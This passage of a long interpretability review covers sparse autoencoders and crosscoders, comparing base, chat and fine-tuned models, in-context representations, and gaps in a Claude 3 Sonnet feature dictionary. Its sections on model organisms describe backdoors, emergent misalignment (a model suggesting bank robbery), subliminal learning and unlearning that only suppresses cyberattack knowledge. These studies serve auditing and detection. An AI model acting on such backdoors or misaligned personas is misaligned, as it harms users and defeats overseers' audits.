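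To score a latent, they had a language model write an explanation of when it fires, and then had it use the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in new examples were ones that activate the latent. The control scored near chance, but in many settings the untrained and randomized networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was larger in the smallest models. (Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer models.)

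One possible reason is that language already consists of many rare features, and random weights pass them on. Suppose an activation is Dz, where z lists the strengths of the input's features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

W(Dz) = (WD)z

The features have the same strengths and only their directions have changed, so an SAE may be able to find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but they don't settle which effect matters more.

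An interpretable latent is not proof of a learned feature. In Pythia-6.9B at step 0, before any training, one latent fires on "trainers", whether the text is about shoes or about software for training doctors. This latent may not mark a feature at all, because an untrained network has no useful later processing that relies on it.

A difference does remain when one looks at how many different tokens activate a latent. If pₖ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token k, the entropy is

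−Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, the average entropy rises in later layers. In randomized models it stays lower, and the latents that fire on many tokens tend to have poor explanations. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and good explanations. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, but word detectors alone would be unlikely to produce this combination.

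The best evidence from the crosscoders also holds up. Ge and colleagues include step 0 among their checkpoints, so their method compares trained networks with an untrained one. A latent with almost zero norm at step 0 did not simply inherit its meaning from random weights. The ablation tests also help, because an untrained network cannot do verb agreement, so there is no such ability for a latent to support.

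Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed Heap and colleagues' experiment by using a trained language model and keeping parts of the SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and worked about as well for editing the model's behaviour. Good scores may therefore be weak evidence about either the network or the dictionary.

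### Features that a shared dictionary can miss

All these methods can only track features that have a latent. Korznikov and colleagues tested how many features get one, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, enough for every feature, and explained 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four SAE types recovered 7% to 9% of the features, and the best, which used a top-k rule, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

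A crosscoder has a further bias, towards features that last. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of inputs with strength s, and exists at m checkpoints. A latent that captures it perfectly lowers the average of the training objective by

p · m · (s² − λs)

With 32 checkpoints, a feature that exists throughout training counts 32 times as much as an equally common and equally strong feature that exists at only one. If there are too few latents for every feature, the short-lived feature is among the first to be left out.

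Anthropic researchers reported a related effect in an informal update on the Transformer Circuits Thread. When they used crosscoders to compare two models, latents exclusive to one model tended to fire often and mix unrelated meanings. Experiments with toy models suggested that this happens because an exclusive latent helps to reconstruct only one model, so it has to explain more to offset its sparsity penalty. To counter this, the researchers set aside some latents for shared features and penalized them less. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a version that reserves 10% of the dictionary and forces each reserved latent to have the same direction in both models. That constraint would suit comparisons between checkpoints less well, since directions rotate during training.

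This bias affects one of Ge and colleagues' main findings, that most emergent features last for more than 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and survives to the end is present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%, so they conclude that models retain what they learn. But a crosscoder is more likely to assign a latent to a feature that lasts, so the count may omit short-lived ones. The later checkpoints are also far apart, with only eight between steps 47,000 and 143,000, and the crosscoder would miss a feature that appeared and disappeared between two of them.

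## What fine-tuning and long training add or remove

Few people use a base model, which is a language model after its initial training to predict text. Developers usually fine-tune it into a chat assistant or a specialist model by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. If fine-tuning only redirects features the base model already has, one dictionary could work, with some relabelling, for every model made from that base.

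Most researchers have leaned towards redirection. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) cite work by Jain, Kirk and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning modulates existing capabilities rather than creating entirely new ones. They also cite findings that fine-tuned models stay close to their base models in weights and change mostly in the later layers. That resembles the lazy regime, though a small change in weights does not guarantee that the features stay the same. Minder and colleagues think conclusive evidence is still lacking.

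### Latents that only look new

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in the 2024 note that introduced crosscoders, compared a base model with its chat version. Each latent then has two arrows, d_base and d_chat, and a simple score compares their lengths:

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

The score is 0 if the chat model has no arrow, 0.5 if the two models' arrows are equally long, and 1 if the base model has no arrow. Latents seemed to fall into three clean groups around these values. The group near 1 looked like a list of the concepts that fine-tuning had added.

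Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and got 3,176 latents in that group. Most of them were not specific to the chat model. The sparsity penalty caused this error, because it can hide a base model's feature in two ways.

One is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength s in one model's activations, and the latent contributes an amount c towards rebuilding it. The crosscoder pays

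(s − c)² + λc

which is lowest at c = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is smaller than λ/2. Let λ be 1, and let the feature have strength 0.5 in the base model and 1.5 in the chat model. The best contributions are then 0 and 1, so the base arrow vanishes and Δ is 1. The latent looks brand new, yet fine-tuning has only tripled the strength of something old.

The other is decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one latent that has two arrows, or with two latents that fire on the same inputs and have one arrow each. The penalty is the same either way, because it adds up strength times arrow length:

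λf(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) = λf‖d_base‖ + λf‖d_chat‖

So the crosscoder can represent one concept twice, once as "base only" and once as "chat only". Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with vectors pointing in the same direction.

To catch both faults, they took each supposedly new latent's chat arrow and measured how much of it the base model's activations contain. They found the multiplier β that makes β·f(x)·d_chat best fit the base activations, did the same for the chat activations, and divided the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.5/1.5, or a third. Running the same test separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error shows which fault is responsible, because shrinkage leaves the concept in the error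 and decoupling leaves it in the other latents.

This also weakens some of the evidence about pretraining. When a crosscoder penalizes arrow lengths, a latent whose arrow has zero length at an early checkpoint may still have had a weak precursor there. Ge and colleagues checked their arrow lengths against linear probes, which gives some protection against this error.

### What chat training did seem to add

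Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs. The rule doesn't penalize the length of a latent's vector, so short vectors can survive. It also limits how many latents can be active, so using two latents for the same concept wastes one of those places.

The new crosscoder put far fewer latents in the chat-only group, and most of those passed the test. Minder and colleagues found more genuinely chat-specific latents among its 3,176 highest-scoring ones than among the 3,176 from the original version, at every threshold they tried. They saw similar effects in chat models from the Llama 3 family and in models fine-tuned for reasoning and medical knowledge.

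Many of the surviving latents concern situations an assistant has to handle. Several relate to refusing requests, each with its own trigger. One of these fires strongly on a remark about disliking French people but not at all on a question about building a bomb. Other latents respond to false statements by the user, to jokes, and to how long an answer the user wants. One reaches an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to detect questions about the model itself. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, which mark where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins.

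These latents also affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues added chosen latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the half of the latents with the highest scores closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, the same ranking did not help identify which latents closed more of the gap.

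All the latents together closed 78% of the gap over those first tokens but only 59% over whole replies. There, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part it rebuilt. By this measure, a list of what chat training added would leave out at least as much as it contains.

Even a latent that passes every test may not be a new feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that now fires on different inputs. The latent for questions about the model itself could be an old latent for personal questions that chat training narrowed, as the detector for "firm" narrowed to companies during pretraining.

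### Training a single fault into a model

Chat training changes many things at once, so researchers can ask cleaner questions about models deliberately trained to have one known fault, called model organisms. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied ten of them, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some had learned a false fact from invented documents, for example that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. One played a game in which it had to hint at the word "gold" without saying it. Several showed emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad advice, such as risky investment tips, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The last showed subliminal learning, having acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

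Ordinary crosscoders do badly here because the changes are small and rare, so a latent for one of them hardly reduces the reconstruction error. Kassem and colleagues added a term for the difference itself. If a is an activation of the base model and b one of the fine-tuned model, their crosscoder also has to make

‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base)z‖²

small, where z lists the latents' strengths and the two W's hold the arrows. A fifth of the dictionary is reserved for features the models share, and the crosscoder may not use that part to explain the difference. The training text includes replies written by both models, which makes their differences show up more often.

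The method found latents that control the trained behaviour in all ten models, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder. To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues also ran it on two identical copies of a model, and no latent stood out. This test is rather easy, because b − a is exactly zero on any text when the copies are identical. Comparing two copies fine-tuned on different harmless material would be a harder test.

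The evidence most relevant to new features comes from steering the base model, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to its activations while it runs. The base model correctly denied that bakers recommend 450°F when unsteered, but agreed when steered. Steering with the direction for emergent misalignment also made a well-behaved base model give harmful advice. Kassem and colleagues conclude that this direction is a capability the base model already had but did not normally use.

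The preference for cats was an exception. Steering the base model along the recovered direction made it talk more about animals, including dogs and dolphins as well as cats, and when asked for its favourite, it expressed affection for several kinds. Whatever produces the specific preference for cats seems to be only partly present before fine-tuning.

### Writing a feature and reading it

The steering result is another case of the weight-zero problem, but access to the network lets us split the problem into two parts. The network can use a feature only if earlier layers write it into the activations and later layers read it from them. If the later layers compute G(x) from an activation x, steering shows how G(x + αd) differs from G(x). A change in behaviour proves that the later layers respond to direction d, but not that the base model's own activations ever contain much of d.

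So the base model may have been able to read the direction but not write it. The direction would then be absent from the model's activations on ordinary text, and a dictionary fitted to those activations would have no entry for it. An auditor with a perfect list of what the base model writes could still be surprised by a fine-tuned version.

For emergent misalignment, some evidence suggests that the writing half also existed before fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes training GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When then asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank. Using an SAE, OpenAI found several "misaligned persona" latents that were more active after the fine-tuning. Steering along one of them made the misbehaviour stronger or weaker. OpenAI attributes the pattern to descriptions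 of bad behaviour in the text the model had previously learned from, and thinks that fine-tuning strengthens it.

A forum post, *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, partly replicates this in two smaller models. The procedure is to fit SAEs before any fine-tuning, train each model on data such as bad medical advice, and then express the average change in its activations in terms of the SAEs' latents. The change included increases along the latents for villains and for gaslighting.

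This design makes new features much harder to find than old ones. Any change in the activations overlaps with some old latent, whether or not an old feature caused it. In the triangle of three directions, a change along (0, 1) has an overlap of 0.87 with d₂, even though (0, 1) is not one of the three. Kutsyk makes a related point in a forum comment about running a single SAE on both models. If a latent fires in the same way in both, that is good evidence that both have the feature. If it does not fire in one of them, that is only weak evidence that the feature is missing, since that model may represent it in a different direction.

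Models trained to reason at length often backtrack, abandoning a line of thought and trying another. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* identifies a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B that induces backtracking when added to a reasoning model trained from that base model. Because the direction came from the base model's activations, the later training did not create it. According to the paper, however, this direction is only partly responsible for backtracking.

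### Comparing the two models neuron by neuron

These methods all need either a dictionary or a direction, and both depend on how they were fitted. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) compares the neurons themselves. It covers open models with trained-in backdoors (behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger), emergent misalignment and subliminal learning.

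The neurons in question sit in layers that add their results to a running total, which passes through the whole network. On input x, neuron i adds

aᵢ(x) · vᵢ

where aᵢ(x) is how strongly it fires and vᵢ is a fixed vector. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so neuron 2,000 in a layer of the fine-tuned model descends from neuron 2,000 in the same layer of the base model. A researcher can compare the two directly, with no need to match up latents from two dictionaries.

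Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. They looked for the neurons behind each trained behaviour and used the ones they found to build auditing methods that identify the behaviour from the weights. The neurons also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

Comparing a neuron before and after fine-tuning makes the weight-zero problem much easier to handle. If the neuron fires on the same inputs and adds the same vector, only more strongly, fine-tuning has raised a weight. If it adds the same vector but now fires on a trigger phrase, fine-tuning has attached an old output to a new condition. If the inputs it fires on and the vector it adds have both changed so much that neither is recognizable, the neuron does something new. Restoring the neuron's base-model weights then shows whether the behaviour depends on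 the change.

Fine-tuning can reuse old parts and still produce a new feature. Take a hypothetical backdoor that makes a model insult the user whenever a message mentions a certain year. The base model presumably already has neurons that respond to years and neurons that promote rude words, so only the link between them is new. If later layers treat "that year, therefore rudeness" as one unit, then it is a new feature, in the same sense that xy was new to people who already knew x and y. A list of the base model's functions would include both parts but give no warning of the backdoor.

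These kinds of training are also narrow and fairly light, so they are weak evidence about months of reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, where new features have more time to form and would be more useful.

### Knowledge that survives deletion

Fine-tuning can also aim to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping its other abilities, which is called unlearning. Shone and Dunlap tested whether the knowledge is really removed, and Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento sobre* (2026), a news report in Spanish, gives the figures. They used WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with a cyberattack. Across 23 public models that had gone through unlearning, accuracy fell towards chance while general performance held up.

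Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the original model had got right.

According to Infobae, the unlearning methods that score best on the standard test work like a backdoor. After unlearning, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on text about cybersecurity but stay weak on other text. Their output overwhelms the calculation of the answer but doesn't erase what the answer depends on. Other methods seem to let the middle layers compute the answer and then suppress it near the end. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing.

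So an auditor who deleted entries from a dictionary because the model no longer answered the questions would, in most of these cases, be deleting something the model still has. (The other nine models are not proof of successful deletion either. They failed to reveal the knowledge under one more test.)

### How features fade

Further training can also remove abilities unintentionally. A network trained on one task and then on another often becomes much worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting in terms of individual features. It represents each feature as an arrow whose length shows how strongly the layer encodes it. Further training can rotate the arrow or change its length, and either change can do harm.

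One is a loss of capacity, the fraction of a dimension that came to two thirds for each feature in the triangle:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

Two features whose arrows have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart each have a capacity of 0.8. If the first arrow shrinks to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.5 and the other's rises to 0.94. Later layers can't make up for the loss, because the faded feature is now harder to distinguish from its neighbour. If the arrows had been at right angles, shrinking the first would not have reduced its capacity.

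The other harm is a misaligned readout. Suppose a feature lies along (1, 0) and later layers read it along that direction. Training on the second task then turns the feature to (0, 1), where no other feature interferes with it. Its capacity is still 1, but the old readout no longer detects it, so the network behaves as though it had forgotten the feature. Retraining the readout alone recovers it fully.

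Masip and colleagues worked out which features are at risk in a simplified model with a single readout w. On average, a step of training on the new task changes a feature's arrow by

η (βᵢ − Σⱼ γⱼ cᵢⱼ) w

Here η is the learning rate, βᵢ measures how well feature i predicts the new labels, γⱼ is how strongly the readout relies on feature j, and cᵢⱼ is how much features i and j occur together. If the new task never activates feature i, βᵢ and every cᵢⱼ are zero, so the feature's arrow doesn't move.

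However, many training methods use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. If each step multiplies the vector for an unused feature by 0.9999, about 37% of its length is left after 10,000 steps.

Features that both tasks use in conflicting ways are disrupted most. If a feature used to count towards an answer and now counts against it, the two terms in the bracket add up and the arrow moves fast. Additional readouts also make features harder to protect. In a layer with m dimensions, a feature can avoid a single readout by lying anywhere in the other m − 1 dimensions, but p readouts may leave only m − p. Large networks have many readouts from each layer, which suggests that few active features can avoid them all.

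The derivation assumes that training can move each arrow freely, but in real networks the arrows in one layer depend on the weights of the layers before it. Masip and colleagues expect this dependence to make fading more common than rotation, because any one layer can weaken a feature, while preserving its direction depends on many layers together. In their experiments with the simplified model, depth also made forgetting worse. They then used crosscoders to trace features in a Vision Transformer, an image-recognition network, as it learned the classes of a standard set of photographs in stages.

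### When a network stops forming features

Long training can also make a network worse at learning new tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in sequence, each requiring the network to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers, so the hidden features by then gave almost no advantage over the raw pixels. If learning only reweighted a fixed set of good features, training on thousands of tasks should not have caused this decline.

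Over successive tasks, more hidden units stopped responding to any input, and the activations spanned fewer independent directions. A ReLU unit outputs ReLU(w · x + b), so when w · x + b is negative, the output is zero and a small change in w doesn't affect it. If the sum is negative on every input, the gradient is always zero, and training doesn't change the unit's weights unless earlier layers change its inputs. The dormant units that Kunin and colleagues studied, however, still received a gradient.

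Losing directions limits what the remaining units can represent. If 200 of a layer's 512 units are silent, its activations span at most 312 dimensions, and any new feature has to share those dimensions with the old features.

Dohare and colleagues kept their networks learning by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to new random weights. This is similar to cascade-correlation, except that the network stays the same size. A language model usually goes through a few related training stages rather than thousands of separate tasks, so it may never come close to losing its ability to learn.

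### Using an old dictionary on a newer model

Suppose a developer further trains a base model that already has a good feature dictionary. Entries for features that the new training didn't change still apply. If a feature has rotated, its entry keeps its meaning but needs a new direction. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the old direction picks up 87% of the feature's strength and misses a quarter of its squared length. At 60 degrees, it picks up half the strength and misses three quarters of the squared length. If a feature keeps its direction but fires on different inputs, its entry needs a new label. Only a feature that was absent from the base model needs a new entry.

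The first check is to run the old SAE on the new activations, but a higher reconstruction error may come from either new features or rotated old ones. Fitting a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones helps separate these cases. If the map brings the error back down, much of the change was probably existing features changing direction. Wrong labels don't raise the error, so checking them requires looking again at which inputs activate the old latents.

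The best current method for finding the new entries seems to be a crosscoder with a top-k rule and some latents set aside for differences, followed by Minder and colleagues' ratio test and a linear probe on the base model. These all use activations, so they can only find features that the chosen text activates. If that text never contains a backdoor's trigger, the fine-tuned model's activations may look just like the base model's. Its weights will still differ, which is a good reason to compare those as well.

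## Representations formed within a single prompt

A prompt can change how a model represents the words in it without changing the model's weights. If a prompt can also give the model new features, a feature dictionary may lack entries for them even if nobody has retrained the model. An auditor can detect fine-tuning by comparing the model's weights with the old ones, but that comparison would not reveal features formed by a prompt.

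### Words arranged on a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed 16 ordinary words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They took a random walk, moving to a neighbouring word at each step, and gave a language model the words in the order visited. The prompt did not describe the grid. They also tried a hexagonal grid and a ring, for which the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, and four other Llama and Gemma models gave similar results.

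They averaged the model's activations for each word over the latest 50 tokens, then plotted these averages along the two directions in which the averages varied most. Once the model had read enough of the walk, the plot looked like the grid. With the ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other by layer 26, as on the ring.

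Park and colleagues measured the fit with the Dirichlet energy,

Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It would also be low if all the activations were similar, so one version divides it by the same sum over all pairs.

Accuracy here is the total probability that the model gives to neighbours of the current word. In a later replication with 1,400-token walks, accuracy reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, so Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict.

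They also placed the days of the week on a ring in shuffled order. Activations for the days normally form a circle in calendar order. This circle remained in the first two directions of the plot, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first and later switched to the new order. The prompt therefore seems to have added a structure without erasing the old one.

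### Copying and averaging

A model could predict neighbours without any map by copying what followed the same word earlier. Park and colleagues calculated how fast accuracy would rise if the model copied this way and needed to see a word only once or twice. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then quickly. This rules out copying that works almost perfectly after one or two examples, but the model could still be copying in a way that needs more examples.

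A 2026 reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, makes a good case that copying can explain the result. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's activation. Induction heads use this information to find the word that followed the current word when it last appeared. In a random walk, each word is followed by one of its neighbours, so the copied word is always a valid answer.

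Switching off 32 random heads lowered the accuracy only to about 0.85. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads lowered it to about 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to about 0.30. The grid disappeared from the plot without the previous-token heads but remained visible without the induction heads, so the grid alone was not enough for good predictions. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar dependence on induction heads for other artificial sequences. Without these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance, though a model with 3 billion still did somewhat better.

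Previous-token heads could produce the grid by accident. If ten words on a ring have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, the squared distance between any two is 2. Adding to each vector the average of its two neighbours' vectors changes the squared distance to 1 for neighbours, 2.5 for words two steps apart and 3 for all other pairs. Neighbouring pairs' share of the total squared distance across all pairs falls from 22% to 9%, although the original vectors contained no information about the ring. In the reply, one round of the same averaging on 16 random vectors arranged on a grid made the grid appear in the plot.

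This also means no single activation has to contain the whole grid. When "math" follows "plane", its activation lies between the averages for the two words. The grid appears when a researcher averages over many occurrences of "math", each mixed with a different neighbour.

However, previous-token heads work from the start of the text, while the grid takes hundreds of tokens to appear. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a fuller account in which each layer averages over related words anywhere in the text so far. At position k, a word's activation differs from its long-run value by at most an amount proportional to 1/√k, so halving this bound takes four times as much text.

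Many layers of averaging also preserve gradual patterns better than rapid ones. Suppose each vector on the ring of ten becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, five times in a row. A pattern that varies once around the ring keeps 61% of its size, one that varies twice keeps 12%, and one that alternates from word to word vanishes. The patterns that vary once are a sine and a cosine, which together trace a circle. The words' ordinary meanings mostly fade, because a random arrangement scatters related words around the ring. Yang and colleagues prove their result for a simplified transformer with assumed attention patterns, which account for over 70% of the attention connections in real models.

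Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* that models do more than copy from the prompt. They gave Gemma-2-27B walks on a 6-by-6 grid of words and tested it on new five-word walks. It did nearly as well on these as on walks that had appeared once in the prompt. But the grid allows only 120 different steps from one word to the next, and a walk of 1,024 words takes each of them more than eight times on average, so the model could have copied the new walks one step at a time.

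### Whether the model uses the arrangement

Park and colleagues tested whether the model uses the two plotted directions by shifting the last word's activation along them to where another word on the grid would be. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift. Adding a third direction raised the figure to 68%. This shows that the directions affect the model's predictions, but the model may not be using them as a map. Shifting an activation towards another word's position also makes it resemble that word's activation, so an induction head might simply predict what followed that word earlier in the prompt.

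It would be stronger evidence if the model could use the grid for a different task. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. One experiment put the walk either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The activations matched the grid about equally well in both cases. The models reliably predicted a neighbour when the walk was in their reply and they could continue it directly, but struggled when it was in the user's message and formatting tokens came before the answer. Copying would also explain this, because an induction head looks for earlier occurrences of the current token, which was no longer a word from the walk.

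In another experiment, the prompt contained the walk followed by examples of a rule, such as "go two steps down", and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4-by-4 grid they got about 40% right. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models got over 75% right, so applying the rule was not the main difficulty. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, did better when the words formed a line but failed on grids. Lepori and colleagues call representations "inert" when researchers can decode them but the model does not use them for the task.

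Models can sometimes use such representations to answer questions. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 worked demonstrations before the same kind of question. Each demonstration used a new arrangement of words, so the model could not copy the answer from it. Accuracy improved on five differently shaped graphs for all three Qwen3 models they studied most closely.

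Linear probes could recover the graph equally well with and without the demonstrations, but from different directions. A probe fitted to prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. To find out whether the model used the graph, Matsutani and colleagues changed each word's activation h to

h − Π(h − h̄)

where h̄ is the average over all the words and Π keeps only the part that the probe reads (two dimensions, for a grid). They compared the damage with that from removing equally many random dimensions. Removing the graph did more extra damage when the prompt included demonstrations, which is evidence of partial use. Not all of the improvement came from this, since the demonstrations also helped the models rule out wrong answers.

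If a feature has to be something the network uses, a word's position on the grid may be a feature in one prompt but not in another, even when a probe can find it in both.

### New features or new combinations

Suppose word i has its own direction eᵢ, and the prompt places it at angle θᵢ on a ring. One coordinate of the ring then lies along

Σᵢ cos(θᵢ) eᵢ

A dictionary fitted to ordinary text could contain every eᵢ, but the weights cos(θᵢ) depend on the prompt. Sixteen words can be arranged on a 4-by-4 grid in about 2.6 trillion ways, counting rotations and reflections as the same, which is too many for any dictionary to list. If each arrangement has its own features, a list made in advance would miss almost all of them. But if the arrangements are only combinations, 16 entries and a rule for mixing words that occur together would cover them all.

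For the random walks, the evidence favours combinations of existing features over new ones. Averaging produces the grid even from random vectors, the weekdays keep their original circular arrangement, and the attention heads that mix the vectors are a fixed part of the network. The demonstrations complicate this conclusion because they move the graph's representation to new directions and make the model rely on it more. Simple averaging doesn't obviously predict either effect. During such a prompt, the network may well treat grid position as a single feature.

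A dictionary of parts and rules would still provide less than enumerative safety was meant to, because an auditor would have to work out what the rules can build from the listed features. The reply about induction circuits cites work by Yona and colleagues in which examples in a prompt overrode a word's usual meaning. A dictionary entry that is accurate for that word in ordinary text could be misleading in that prompt.

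### Dictionaries that take account of context

Standard SAEs are poorly suited to finding such structure because they encode each token's activation separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that the SAE training objective amounts to assuming that the features at one token are independent of those at earlier tokens, and that the number of active features stays about the same throughout a text. Real activations fit neither assumption. The previous 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variation in an activation, and activations later in a text take more dimensions to describe.

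The sparsity penalty can also remove the traces of neighbouring words, and with them the mixing that produces the grid. If the previous word's trace is weak, the penalty can shrink it to zero, as it did with weak features in the crosscoders that compared base and chat models.

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, temporal feature analysis, splits the activation at token t into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new:

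x̂ₜ = D(pₜ + nₜ)

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions. The predicted strengths pₜ are an average of strengths computed from earlier tokens, weighted by how relevant each token is to the current one. The new strengths nₜ, the only ones that have to be sparse, come from encoding the remainder, xₜ − Dpₜ, with an ordinary sparse rule.

They fitted this to a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, and it reconstructed them about as well as the best standard SAE. The predicted part grouped the words of a story by event, whereas the SAEs mostly grouped them by which word they were. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predicted part reflected the correct reading, while the SAEs reflected the misleading one. The predicted part also separated a user's words from an assistant's in chats, even though they had fitted it to a model without chat training.

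In Park and colleagues' task, which places nine words on a grid, the SAE latents showed the grid only partially, while the predicted part showed it clearly. Some of that clarity may come from the method, because pₜ is an average over earlier tokens and averaging neighbours can create a grid. Editing the predicted part is a better test. Replacing the last word's predicted part with another word's changed the model's next prediction as the grid would require for four of the nine words. None of the SAEs allowed such edits. Four out of nine is a modest success, but it suggests that the method captures something the model uses.

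The predicted part can have many active latents at once, so its meaning lies in the overall pattern rather than in a few labeled entries, and the method doesn't really add a longer list of features. The split can also fail: in Llama models, the new part sometimes dominated during training until Lubana and colleagues changed the sparsity rule, and in a late layer the predicted part never became dominant.

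*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) stays closer to an ordinary dictionary by learning how long each latent's influence lasts. The signal along a latent's direction persists after the token that activated it, and adding the latent's strengths from earlier tokens helps reconstruct later activations. This should suit the random walks fairly well, because if "apple" leaves a fading trace at the next word, "bird", two ordinary latents can describe the mixture without a new entry for the pair.

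## London boroughs missing from a dictionary of Claude 3 Sonnet

Even if a network's features never change, a dictionary can miss some of them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. They fitted three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, to the activations halfway through the model. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

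To search for a concept, the researchers gave Sonnet a phrase naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. A latent explained as "mid-20th-century physicists" would not count as a latent for Feynman, but one explained as "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" just barely would.

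The 60% figure could be too high or too low. The search would have missed a borough's latent if it ranked sixth. A latent can also pass the test and still fire mostly on other things. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the dictionary's best-known entry, the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent, usually fires on text unrelated to the bridge.

A missing latent also doesn't prove that the SAE missed a feature. Templeton and colleagues note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Sonnet might represent Bexley in the same way, from "London", "suburb" and "south-east", and so have no separate Bexley feature. The search results can't distinguish this from a real gap in the dictionary, because they don't show how later layers use the information.

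Templeton and colleagues think that Sonnet has many more features than they found, and that larger SAEs might extract them. Some concepts appeared only in the larger dictionaries. For example, the two larger ones had a group of latents for earthquakes with no apparent counterpart in the smallest. But many of the extra latents were finer versions of old ones. The smallest dictionary's latent for San Francisco became two latents in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest.

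### How common a concept has to be

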